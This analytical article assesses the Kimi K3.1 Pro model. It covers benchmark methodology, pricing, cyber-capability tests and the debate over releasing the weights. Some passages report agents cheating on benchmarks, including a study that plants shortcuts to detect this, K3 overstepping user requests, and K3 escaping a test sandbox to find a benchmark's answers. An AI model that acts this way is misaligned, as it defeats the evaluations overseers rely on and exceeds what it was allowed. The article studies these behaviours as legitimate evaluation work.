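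K3.1 Pro scored 31.5%, compared with 65.0% for Opus 5.5, 53.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 50.0% for GPT-6 Astra. In July, Moonshot had reported 77.8% for K3, but that was the raw score, which is the average share of tests that the rebuilt programs pass. The newer score is the share of programs that pass a threshold. If an agent rebuilds two programs, and one passes all 100 of its tests while the other passes 90 of 100, the raw score is 95%. If the threshold is every test, the newer score is 50%. Comparing K3's score with K3.1 Pro's therefore doesn't show whether the model improved. Maier also points out that Moonshot chose the threshold itself.

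Much of the difficulty is working out what the reference program is supposed to do. The documentation covers only part of its behaviour, so the agent has to try inputs, guess the rule behind the outputs, write code for it and compare its own program with the reference again. In the original ProgramBench study, four leading agents used 23% to 34% of their actions to run the reference program. An agent that stops exploring too early can write clean code that handles every documented case and still fails the tests.

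The other weak result is on sudo L7, a 60-task test from the data company Surge AI. It is named after the L7 job grade, which large technology companies give to very senior engineers. The agent has to find its way around unfamiliar systems, choose a design, notice hidden risks, and recognise when working code should not be released. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page lists K3.1 Pro at 16.7%, the equivalent of 10 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 50.6%, followed by Opus 5.5 with 45.6%. GPT-6 Astra has 31.1%. K3.1 Pro ties for sixth place with Qwen 3.8 Max, just ahead of Muse Wonder 1.0 and Gemini 4 Argon, which both have 16.1%.

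In both tests, the agent must decide for itself what counts as good work. Training that relies on automatic checks may not teach this well, because a check needs a definition of success before the agent starts. But such training alone can't explain the lower scores, because the closed models that scored higher almost certainly trained on automatically checked tasks too. Without comparable results for K3, it is also unclear whether the extra training helped a little with this kind of work or not at all.

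### Passing the tests without doing the job

Strict tests make a benchmark harder to pass honestly, but they don't rule out the kind of cheating that Moonshot tried to penalise in K3's training. For example, an agent might find the expected answers somewhere on the computer, so a higher score could partly reflect better cheating.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes a way to measure this by building a shortcut into each task so that software can detect whether the agent used it. In the billing example, the shortcut might be a file with the correct due dates in a folder the agent has no reason to open. The usual approach is to have people or another language model read the agent's actions and judge whether it cheated, but both can be wrong. The study also compares prompts that give the agent different amounts of information about the shortcut, to test whether instructions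 can prevent forms of cheating that their writer did not foresee.

Efroni published the work in August, two months before K3.1 Pro came out, so it has no result for the new model. The tasks and the weights of both Kimi models are public, so an outside laboratory could run the comparison. The result would be especially informative because either better skills or better cheating would produce a large gain on Terminal-Bench. The Agent Arena figures are some reassurance, since K3.1 Pro's commands failed less often than K3's in user sessions, which have no hidden tests to exploit.

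### The simulated human that learned to walk

Moonshot's most detailed example of debugging is an internal project in which K3.1 Pro built a simulator of human walking. It started from *human-atlas*, an open-source anatomical model with 296 skeletal parts, including cartilage, and 402 muscle parts. K3.1 Pro also had to build the physics, a controller that sets how hard each muscle pulls, and software to train the controller and evaluate the result.

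The work took 167 missions, presumably separate stages of the project, and 420 independent reviews. K3.1 Pro looked at the results of each experiment, diagnosed what had gone wrong and changed the controller. The simulated person collapsed within seconds at first, but by the end it walked continuously with alternating strides for 11.2 seconds, about 20 steps at an ordinary human pace.

The arms did not move properly. K3.1 Pro first tried reward shaping, which means adding terms to the controller's reward to encourage a particular behaviour. For example, the controller might earn a bonus whenever an arm swings forward with the opposite leg. This did not improve the motion. Someone could keep adjusting the size of the bonus for a very long time, because each setting produces a slightly different walk and some look like progress.

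Moonshot AI reports that K3.1 Pro instead ran "open-loop probes" of the simulator. Normally the controller works in a closed loop, sensing the body's position and correcting the muscles' pull many times a second. Those corrections hide the source of a fault, since a bad movement could come from the reward, the controller or the physics. An open-loop probe sends the muscles a fixed command and makes no corrections. If a steady pull on one shoulder muscle moves the arm the wrong way, the fault must be in the physics, because the reward and the controller were not involved.

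The fault was indeed in the physics. K3.1 Pro found and corrected 36 errors in the moment arms of the shoulder muscles, according to Maier's account of the launch post. A moment arm is the distance between a joint's centre and the line along which a muscle pulls, and it determines the turning force:

turning force = pull × moment arm

The muscle pulls with 200 newtons at a moment arm of 3 centimetres, which produces a torque of 6 newton-metres on the arm. If the simulator has the sign of the moment arm wrong, the same pull turns the arm backwards with equal torque. A larger bonus for swinging the arm forward cannot correct the sign. The controller would learn to use another muscle, or to throw the arm forward by twisting the trunk, and the walk would look odd for reasons that are hard to trace.

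K3.1 Pro stopped adjusting the part it had been working on and tested an assumption that part relied on, which is good debugging practice. A programmer faces the same choice when a billing program still prints wrong dates after several changes to the date calculation. The fault might be in a table that lists February as having 31 days. Checking the entry for February would reveal this, while further changes to the calculation would only produce new wrong dates.

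Moonshot attributes K3.1 Pro's ability to do such long coding projects to the larger RL run. This is plausible because an agent that keeps refining a hopeless approach never gets the reward, so training on long tasks should make it more likely to change course. But Moonshot describes only K3.1 Pro's work on the project, so K3 might have made the same switch. K3.1 Pro also built the simulator and may have introduced some of the 36 errors it later corrected. In that case, the example shows an agent recovering from its own mistakes, which is valuable but different from finding faults in somebody else's code.

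Maier calls the project "an illustrative anecdote, not a measurement". The distinction matters because a company can choose which results to publish. Suppose it tries 20 ambitious projects and publishes the best one. A model that succeeds at half of such projects is practically certain to produce at least one success, but a model that succeeds at only a tenth of them still has an 88% chance. A single published success is therefore weak evidence of how reliable a model is.

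The example shows that K3.1 Pro can sometimes sustain a technical investigation over many stages and find a fault several layers below the symptom. To measure how often it can do this, testers would need to plant known errors in a set of simulators, give K3 and K3.1 Pro several attempts each with the same time and tools, and count the errors each model found.

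## Results in office work, research and reasoning, and the cost of running the model

Outside coding, K3.1 Pro improved most on multi-step tasks that use tools, and much less on hard questions with a single answer. Franzen lists Artificial Analysis's results for both models. The last column of the table gives the share of K3's missing points that K3.1 Pro recovered. On AutomationBench-AA, for example, K3 fell 42 points short of a perfect score and K3.1 Pro recovered 15 of them, or 36%.

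| Test | What the model does | K3 | K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | Missing points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA | Operates simulated business software | 58% | 73% | 70% | 36% |
| GDPval-AA | Produces files for office tasks | 1,534 Elo | 1,846 Elo | 1,866 Elo | Does not apply |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answers expert questions from many fields | 47% | 52% | 61% | 9% |
| SciCode | Writes scientific programs | 59% | 61% | — | 5% |
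| CritPt | Solves research-level physics problems | 23% | 25% | 32% | 3% |

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the same calculation gives 62%.

### Business software and office documents

For AutomationBench-AA, Artificial Analysis uses 657 private tasks from a benchmark by the automation company Zapier. The agent works in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. After a programmer fixes the billing bug, for example, an agent might have to find every customer who received a wrong invoice, send each a corrected copy and update their records. The score for a task is the share of these objectives that the agent completes. A task can also have guardrails, which are actions the agent must not take, such as writing to customers whose invoices were right. An agent that completes four of five objectives scores 80%, or zero if it also breaks a guardrail.

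The combined score doesn't show how much of K3.1 Pro's 15-point gain over K3 came from completing more objectives and how much from breaking fewer guardrails. Fewer broken guardrails would suggest that the new training curbed K3's habit of doing more than the user asked. With 657 tasks, chance can move a score by about three points either way, which is too small to explain the gain over K3 but could explain the three-point lead over Opus 5.5.

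GDPval-AA has 220 office tasks that end in files, such as a report or a spreadsheet. A panel of AI judges compares two models' files for the same task, and many such comparisons give each model an Elo rating, as in chess. The usual formula for the share of comparisons that a model rated A should win against a model rated B is

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

K3.1 Pro is 312 points above K3, so the exponent is −0.78 and the judges should prefer K3.1 Pro's files to K3's about 86% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Opus 5.5 is 20 points above K3.1 Pro, so the judges should prefer K3.1 Pro's files to Opus 5.5's about 47% of the time.

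A small but consistent advantage, such as always laying out documents better, could let a model win nearly every comparison with one whose analysis is equally good. K3 had room to improve its presentation. On AA-Briefcase, a test built around office projects that last several weeks, Artificial Analysis rated K3's analysis at 1,754 in July, about level with Claude Fable 5, but its presentation at 1,471, well below GPT-5.6 Sol's 1,660. Some of the 312 points may therefore reflect better presentation.

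K3.1 Pro also does well on long documents. It scores 31% on GDP.pdf, a Surge AI benchmark, compared with 26% for Opus 5.5. The benchmark has 100 questions about professional documents totaling 4,592 pages, and an answer counts only if it meets every criterion for its question. The scores look low because each question has almost 13 criteria on average. A model that met each criterion 91% of the time, independently of the others, would pass about 31% of the questions.

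Moonshot also reports that K3.1 Pro scored 64.4 on OfficeQA Pro v2, which tests the analysis of financial documents, against 62.2 for Opus 5.5 and 54.4 for GPT-6 Astra. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of complex agent tasks, it scored 43.2, against 42.6 for Opus 5.5 and 41.8 for GPT-6 Astra. Those last two leads mean little, because Moonshot's table mixes its own tests with outside scores. Neither comparison includes K3, so the results don't show what effect the added training had.

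### Better at carrying out tasks, or better at reasoning?

Franzen reads the independent results as stronger evidence that K3.1 Pro carries out tasks better than that it improved equally in every kind of reasoning. This is plausible given how Moonshot trained the model. A model gets most of its factual knowledge from pre-training, and K3.1 Pro had no new pre-training run. RL in environments with tools can teach a model to check a record before changing it, but it teaches the model few new facts about subjects such as medieval history.

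The pattern has other possible causes, though. Raschka warns in a guide to Artificial Analysis's scores that readers cannot tell from a difference between two scores which design choice produced it. Moonshot's hundreds of RL domains may have included many office tasks and few physics problems. In that case, the gain on CritPt would be small because of the choice of training tasks, and RL on more physics problems might have made it larger.

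The question tests may also be less sensitive. If the original CritPt had 70 questions, like its second version, a two-point gain would mean between one and two more correct answers. Artificial Analysis had marked SciCode as "under review" when K3.1 Pro came out, and it dropped the test from its main index days later. Faulty questions limit how much a better model can gain on a test.

Results on newer versions of two of the tests further complicate the comparison. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced CritPt with the 40 hardest questions of a revised version and let models use a code-execution tool. K3.1 Pro's score rose from 25% to 45%, even though the easiest questions had been left out. Being able to run calculations probably helped a great deal. But Opus 5.5's score rose more, from 32% to 61%, despite K3.1 Pro's main advantage having been in using tools.

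Humanity's Last Exam also has a refined version, HLE-Diamond, with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Opus 5.5 scored 61% on the original and 68% on HLE-Diamond, while K3.1 Pro scored 52% and 37%. One possible explanation is that K3.1 Pro has less knowledge than Opus 5.5 and that HLE-Diamond has a larger share of knowledge questions than the original. Another is that K3.1 Pro had learned published answers to some of the original questions and lost that advantage when the test's makers revised the set. Separate scores for the two halves of HLE-Diamond would help to decide between these explanations. In either case, K3.1 Pro's 52% on the original probably overstates its ability relative to Opus 5.5.

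Franzen's reading is still the most natural one, especially about knowledge. It is less certain about reasoning, because long office tasks also require reasoning. For example, an agent that works out which customers received a wrong invoice has to reason about dates as well as operate the software. Running K3 and K3.1 Pro on the revised CritPt questions, with and without the code tool, would be a fairer test of how much their reasoning differs.

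### Fewer false claims, by Moonshot's count

Moonshot also reports that K3.1 Pro makes fewer factual mistakes than K3. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), 8.3% of K3.1 Pro's claims were false in Moonshot's "own stress test", compared with 23.4% of K3's. Constantin gives no details of how Moonshot built the test, such as which subjects it covered, how Moonshot chose the questions or who judged the claims.

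Those details matter because a model can lower its share of false claims by having learned more facts, looking things up, or leaving out uncertain claims. An answer with three false claims out of 36 has a false share of 8.3%, but it may be less useful than one with 100 claims, of which 90 are right. The choice of questions could also exaggerate the improvement. If Moonshot collected questions that K3 had already answered incorrectly, almost any other model would look better on them.

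The closest independent test is AA-Omniscience, in which models answer 3,000 factual questions and may decline to answer. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not get right, so declining lowers the rate. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) published the accuracy and hallucination rate of K3 and an earlier model, Kimi K2.6. The other figures in this table follow from those two measures.

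| | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 33% | 46% |
| Wrong answers | 26% | 28% |
| Declined | 41% | 26% |
| Hallucination rate | 39% | 51% |
| Wrong share of the answers given | 44% | 37% |

K3 answered more questions correctly than K2.6 but was also more likely to guess when it lacked the answer. Its hallucination rate therefore rose, even though a smaller share of the answers it gave were wrong. Moonshot's "share of false claims" resembles the second measure. A fall in that share from 23.4% to 8.3% would benefit users, but it would not show that K3.1 Pro is better at identifying questions it can't answer.

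AA-Omniscience counted towards K3.1 Pro's overall score from Artificial Analysis, so Artificial Analysis has tested the model on it, but Franzen's table of independent results omits the AA-Omniscience results. Comparing K3.1 Pro's accuracy and hallucination rate with K3's on the same version of the questions would be the best available check on Moonshot's claim.

### One index with several versions

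The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of several test results. Most coverage of K3.1 Pro cites it, but Artificial Analysis changes the tests often, and scores from different versions of the index are not comparable.

| Version | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1, used in July 2026 | 57 | — | — |
| 4.3.2, used at K3.1 Pro's launch | 44 | 55 | 58 |
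| 5, from 27 October 2026 | — | 46 | 58 |

K3.1 Pro scores 11 points higher than K3 on version 4.3.2, the only version in the table with results for both models. K3's launch score of 57 and K3.1 Pro's 55 come from different versions, so the difference between them doesn't show that the model got slightly worse.

K3's score on the Artificial Analysis index fell by 13 points between versions, although the model had not changed. In version 4.3, Artificial Analysis moved from Terminal-Bench 2.1 to 4.0 and replaced a test of simulated banking tasks with AutomationBench-AA. K3 had scored 88% on the old Terminal-Bench and scored 13% on the new one. If Terminal-Bench counted for 10% of the index, as it does in version 5, this change alone would have lowered K3's index score by about 7.5 points. At the same weight, K3.1 Pro's 67% on the new Terminal-Bench would account for 5.4 points of its 11-point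 lead over K3, so roughly half of the lead could come from one test on which K3 did unusually badly.

The individual tests also have different versions. K3 scored 53% on AutomationBench-AA in July, five points below the figure in Franzen's October table. K3's GDPval-AA rating was 1,668 in July and 1,534 in October, after Artificial Analysis had moved to a new version of the test. Subtracting K3's July rating from K3.1 Pro's October rating would give a gain of 178 points instead of 312, and an expected win rate of 74% instead of 86%.

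K3.1 Pro's score fell from 55 to 46 in version 5, while Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. GPT-6 Astra went from two points behind K3.1 Pro to 11 points ahead. Artificial Analysis had removed GDPval-AA, on which K3.1 Pro was nearly level with the leader, and added or upgraded tests on which K3.1 Pro is far behind. Each test's contribution to the 12-point gap between K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 is the difference between their scores on that test multiplied by the test's weight.

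| Test in version 5 | Weight | Opus 5.5 | K3.1 Pro | Points of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46% | 28% at most | At least 2.7 |
| CritPt v2, hard questions | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |

FrontierCode 2.0 grades code changes on whether a project's maintainers would accept them. The 28% is the score of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which Artificial Analysis names as the best open-weight model on that test. Artificial Analysis counts K3.1 Pro as open-weight elsewhere in the same announcement, so K3.1 Pro presumably scored no higher. These four tests account for about 11 of the 12 points, and the other tests in the index nearly cancel each other out.

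K3.1 Pro's lower score on version 5 more likely reflects the greater weight that version gives to science and expert knowledge than training on the public tests. Tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of version 5, so a drop in score might suggest such training, but that explanation doesn't fit the details well. Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, which contribute more than half of the gap, are not among the private tests, and K3.1 Pro does well on AutomationBench-AA, which is private.

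### About three months behind the best closed models

K3.1 Pro's standing on the index had hardly changed by early December. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put its score at roughly 46 to 47, about 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models.

A gap in points is hard to interpret, so Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, converted it into time. He used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a separate measure that keeps one continuous scale as the tests change. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it had grown to 93 days by 3 December, when the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored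 368.

The gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so its size depends on when someone measures it. EconoTimes misreads the 93 days as the time K3.1 Pro took to reach the closed model's level. The starting point also matters, because Moonshot had been selling access to K3.1 Pro since 23 October, when the gap was 52 days, but nobody could download the model yet.

The method also turns small differences in score into large differences in time. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, scored 323, 14 points below K3.1 Pro, but its gap was 177 days. The best score among closed models jumps with each major release, and the two models happened to match different releases. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

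K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot released its weights in July, so K3.1 Pro was about a month closer at its release. Epoch AI, a research organisation with its own capability index, found an average gap of four months between the best open-weight and closed models since January 2026. By either measure, K3.1 Pro was closer to the closed models at its release than open-weight models usually are.

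### What it costs to use

Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro. Input still stored on its servers from an earlier request costs $0.20 per million tokens. All three prices are a third lower than K3's.

The low price for stored input matters a great deal for agents because the model rereads their growing history at every step. An agent working on the billing program for 50 steps might write 1,000 tokens at each step and receive another 1,000 in test results or file contents. Over the whole task it would write 50,000 tokens and receive 50,000, while the model would reread about 2.4 million.

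| | Tokens | K3 | K3.1 Pro | K3.1 Pro Highspeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 50,000 | $0.75 | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| New input | 50,000 | $0.15 | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| Stored history | 2,400,000 | $0.72 | $0.48 | $0.48 |
| Total | | $1.62 | $1.08 | $1.68 |

Rereading the history costs nearly as much as writing the output. If the servers stored no input, the same job would cost about $5.40 on K3.1 Pro. The Highspeed version costs 56% more for this job, rather than twice as much, because its price for stored input is the same.

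These totals assume that every model uses the same number of tokens. K3.1 Pro would cost more than K3 if it needed over 1.5 times as many. Artificial Analysis found that K3.1 Pro used 150 million output tokens to complete version 4.3.2 of the index, which would cost $1,500 at Moonshot's prices. K3 used 132 million in July, but on a different set of tests, so the two counts don't show which model uses more tokens for the same work.

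The same problem affects the cost per task, an average weighted by each test's share of the index. K3 cost $0.94 per task on version 4.1 of the index, and K3.1 Pro cost $2.11 on version 4.3.2, but the newer version of the index may simply have had longer tasks. On AA-Briefcase, which consists of long office projects, K3 cost $10.57 per task.

Comparisons within one version are safer. On version 4.1, K3 cost about half as much per task as Claude Opus 4.8, which cost $1.80. *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴* (송, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro cost 2.8 times less per task than Opus 5.5 on version 4.3.2, which puts Opus 5.5 at about $5.90. Moonshot's prices are half of Anthropic's, as Willison notes, which explains a factor of two. The remaining factor of 1.4 suggests that Opus 5.5 used more tokens per task or got less of its input from storage. K3.1 Pro is wordier than most models, but apparently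 no wordier than Opus 5.5 at maximum effort.

K3.1 Pro generates about 77 tokens a second, slightly below the average of 81. In the billing example, writing 50,000 tokens would take about 11 minutes, plus the time the agent spends waiting for its tools. Highspeed would take four or five minutes at its advertised speed.

On version 5 of the index, Opus 5.5 costs $10.04 per task, about 70% more than on version 4.3.2. K3.1 Pro's strongest competitor on price is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which charges the same per million input and output tokens. It scores 55 on version 5, nine points more than K3.1 Pro, at $1.27 per task. For a customer who only wants API access, K3.1 Pro is therefore a cheap alternative to Opus 5.5, but not obviously to every closed model.

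## Removing cyberattack material from the training data

Unlike closed models, K3.1 Pro can run on anybody's hardware, which makes its ability to break into software harder to control. On its own service, Moonshot can refuse requests, watch for misuse, close accounts and tighten its safeguards later. It can do very little of this once copies of the weights have spread, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) explains. Moonshot therefore tried to limit what the model learned by removing material on cyberattacks from its training data.

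### What Moonshot removed and what it kept

As Moonshot AI scaled up post-training, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker misuse a program. Moonshot AI traced the improvement to security material in the general mid-training data and security tasks among the joint RL environments. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks. Maier comments that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, although somebody had chosen to include the security tasks.

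Ordinary coding and security work are not always easy to tell apart. Correcting the due dates in the billing program is ordinary coding, and checking whether a stranger could read other customers' invoices is security work, but finding out why an unusual invoice crashes the program could be either. A strict filter would remove useful debugging practice, while a loose one would leave in much of the material Moonshot wanted to exclude.

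Moonshot also applied the filter only after pre-training, so the weights still contain whatever the model had learned about security by then. If Moonshot started from the finished K3, K3.1 Pro also inherited any security skills from K3's post-training.

About a week before the launch, the Chinese government proposed export controls on AI for hacking. AsiaOne reports that the draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates or mutates malware, and restrict tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. Moonshot had to filter the data before it trained the model, so the draft probably did not prompt the removal, but the company may have expected such controls.

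### Two versions of the same model

Moonshot trained two versions by the same recipe, one with the security material and one without it, and compared them on its in-house test, xdev-bench-hard. *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (Antipov, 2026) describes the test, whose tasks recreate real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the JavaScript program Node.js and the mail server Exim. The model receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint. It has to write a working exploit (code that uses the flaw to take control of the program) and retrieve a secret string from the sandbox as proof. It has three attempts, with no strict limit on time or tokens.

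The first column of figures in the table comes from Moonshot. The four scores are exactly what a test with 21 tasks would produce, and the other two columns follow from that number.

| Model | Solved within three attempts | Tasks solved, if there are 21 | Implied success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 | 13% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 | 48% |
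| K3.1 Pro, with the security material | 90.5% | 19 | 54% |

K3.1 Pro would have gained 57.2 points over K3 with the security material. The released version gained 47.7, so removing the material reduced the gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

Allowing three attempts makes the effect look smaller than it is, because a model that fails once can still pass. The last column gives the estimated success rate of a single attempt, assuming that every task is equally hard and that the attempts are independent. By that estimate, removing the material undid more than a quarter of the gain.

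The test may also be too small to measure the effect well. If it has 21 tasks, the two versions of K3.1 Pro differ by only two tasks. Two equally good models, each with an 86% chance of passing each task, would differ by at least that much about half the time. The same scores would also fit a test with 42 or 63 tasks, which would make chance a less likely explanation. Even with 21 tasks, the rise from 7 passed by K3 to 17 by the released model is too large to be explained by chance.

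### How much comes from general coding practice

The released model solves more than twice as many tasks as K3, even though Moonshot took the security material out of its later training. According to Antipov, Moonshot's explanation is that getting better at programming, finding bugs and carrying out long sequences of actions also makes a model better at security tasks. This is plausible, since an agent looking for a vulnerability does much the same work as one fixing the billing bug. K3 also had trouble with shell commands, so it may have failed some of the tasks for reasons that had little to do with security.

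But the comparison does not show that general coding practice produced all of the 47.7-point gain. Some of it may come from security knowledge in K3's pre-training that the model could not use well until it became a better agent, or from material that the filter missed.

The security material could have taught the model a lot even though removing it lowered the score only slightly. Suppose the added coding practice alone would raise the score from 33% to 81%, the security material alone would raise it to 75%, and both together would raise it to 90.5% because they teach many of the same skills. Removing the security material would then lower the score by only 9.5 points, although it could have supplied most of the gain by itself. To measure what the security material teaches on its own, Moonshot would have to train another version with that material but without the added coding practice.

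Moonshot says the model's ordinary coding performance stayed high. Confirming that the filter did not reduce that performance would require scores for both versions on an ordinary coding test such as Terminal-Bench.

### Finding and fixing flaws

Outside tests also show a steep rise, but in defensive work. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a Cyber Index that combines three tests of how well a model finds and fixes vulnerabilities when it can read the source code. CWE-Bench-AA has 120 tasks in which the model looks for a flaw in a given part of a program and repairs it without breaking anything else. DeepsecBench-AA compares the flaws a model finds with a list that experts have confirmed. CyberGym-E2E-AA covers 131 open-source projects, and the model must find a memory error, reproduce it and fix it.

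Franzen reports that K3 scored 58% on CyberGym-E2E-AA and K3.1 Pro scored 95%, while the combined Cyber Index rose from 41% to 64%. If the index weights its three tests equally, CyberGym-E2E-AA accounts for about 12 of the 23 points gained, and the average of the other two tests rose from about 33% to 49%. K3.1 Pro is therefore much better at repairing memory errors than at the tasks in the other two tests.

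Artificial Analysis does not ask models to build working exploits, so these results cannot be used to check Moonshot's 81%. They do suggest that the removal left most of the defensive skill in place. It cannot have lowered the CyberGym-E2E-AA score by more than five points, because K3.1 Pro is only five points short of a perfect score. The skill is also useful to attackers, who have to find a flaw before they can exploit it.

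### Government tests of K3

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested K3 together in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two kinds of task. One is ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Models get credit for each stage they reach on the way to a complete exploit. K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model before K3, scored 24%.

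On ExploitBench, K3 did not reach the final stage, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 flaws. The American models reached it on 20 on average. K3 passed a third of Moonshot's test, which requires the same final stage. The two tests use different software, and the hints, repeated attempts and loose limits probably made Moonshot's easier. K3.1 Pro's 81% on Moonshot's test therefore doesn't show that it would match the American models on ExploitBench, or that it could break into eight programs out of ten.

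The other task was an attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access, though the simulation had no defenders and raised no alarms. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. Constantin reports that in August, K3 got out of a test sandbox and found a benchmark's answers online.

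The institutes published their assessment of K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. For K3.1 Pro, outside testers had 12 days between the launch and the promised date for the weights, but neither institute appears to have published a test of the new model. Rerunning ExploitBench would be especially useful because the test is not Moonshot's own and K3 never completed an exploit on it, so even a few successes would clearly show progress.

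### Whether outsiders could train the skill back

Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can train K3.1 Pro further, including on the kind of material Moonshot removed. At the launch, Antipov wrote that nobody yet knew how hard it would be to restore the weakened skills, and that Moonshot had offered no independent evidence that its method would hold up.

Removing data should be harder to reverse than training a model to refuse. A model that refuses still has the skill, so further training only has to make it comply. K3.1 Pro missed some of the practice that builds the skill, and anyone trying to restore it would need suitable tasks, working checks and a lot of computing power. Applied Compute's work on K3 shows that an outside company can retrain all the parameters of a model this size. Training only a small number of added parameters would be cheaper and might be enough, because the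 model already solves most of the tasks.

Judging by Moonshot's own comparison, training the released model on the removed material would presumably raise its score by 9.5 points, to about 90.5%. That gain is much smaller than the released model's existing 47.7-point lead over K3. A group that trained the model specifically for attacks might get a higher score, but it could have done that with an unfiltered model too. Moonshot could measure how durable the removal is by training the released model on the removed material and recording how much compute it takes to reach 90.5%.

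### The argument over releasing the weights

Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It believes K3.1 Pro meets that standard because the model still trails closed models that have been public for at least three months. On the in-house test, K3.1 Pro also trails DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model. The version with the security material would have beaten V4.1-Flash, so the removal kept K3.1 Pro from being the strongest of the open-weight models compared on this test.

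If the test has only 21 tasks, those positions depend on one or two of them. The order is reversed on the Cyber Index, where K3.1 Pro scored 64% and an October version of V4.1 Flash scored 57%. That index measures defence, so it does not contradict Moonshot's claim about attacks, but it makes DeepSeek's lead weak evidence that K3.1 Pro adds nothing new to what open models can do.

The comparison with closed models has a different weakness because it measures what the models can do, while the risk also depends on what an attacker can get them to do. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. A somewhat less capable open-weight model may therefore be more useful to a criminal than a stronger closed one that refuses the request or reports the account.

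Critics also object to the standard itself. Maier points out that 81% on real exploit tasks is high for a model that anyone can download, and that outsiders cannot check the comparison with closed models because the test is private. A rule that only requires an open model to stay behind the frontier sets no limit on its ability. The score rose from 33.3% to 81% in a little over three months, and if closed models keep improving, the same rule will allow an even stronger release next time.

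Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations inspect their own software, particularly old programs that nobody has checked for years, and that such abilities should spread gradually. The Cyber Index results support the first claim, since K3.1 Pro is clearly good at finding and repairing certain flaws. But a company willing to send its code to Moonshot can get the same help through the API. The weights matter most to banks, government agencies and others that must keep their code on their own machines. Attackers benefit from the weights because Moonshot cannot see their requests.

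Many individual attackers and defenders lack the hardware to run the model, but a well-funded criminal group or a state can get it. Filtering the data probably reduced the model's cyberattack ability somewhat. Waiting for the institutes to repeat their July tests would have been another precaution, and might have delayed the release by only a few weeks. If the institutes repeat the tests now and the results are bad, Moonshot can restrict its own service but cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded.
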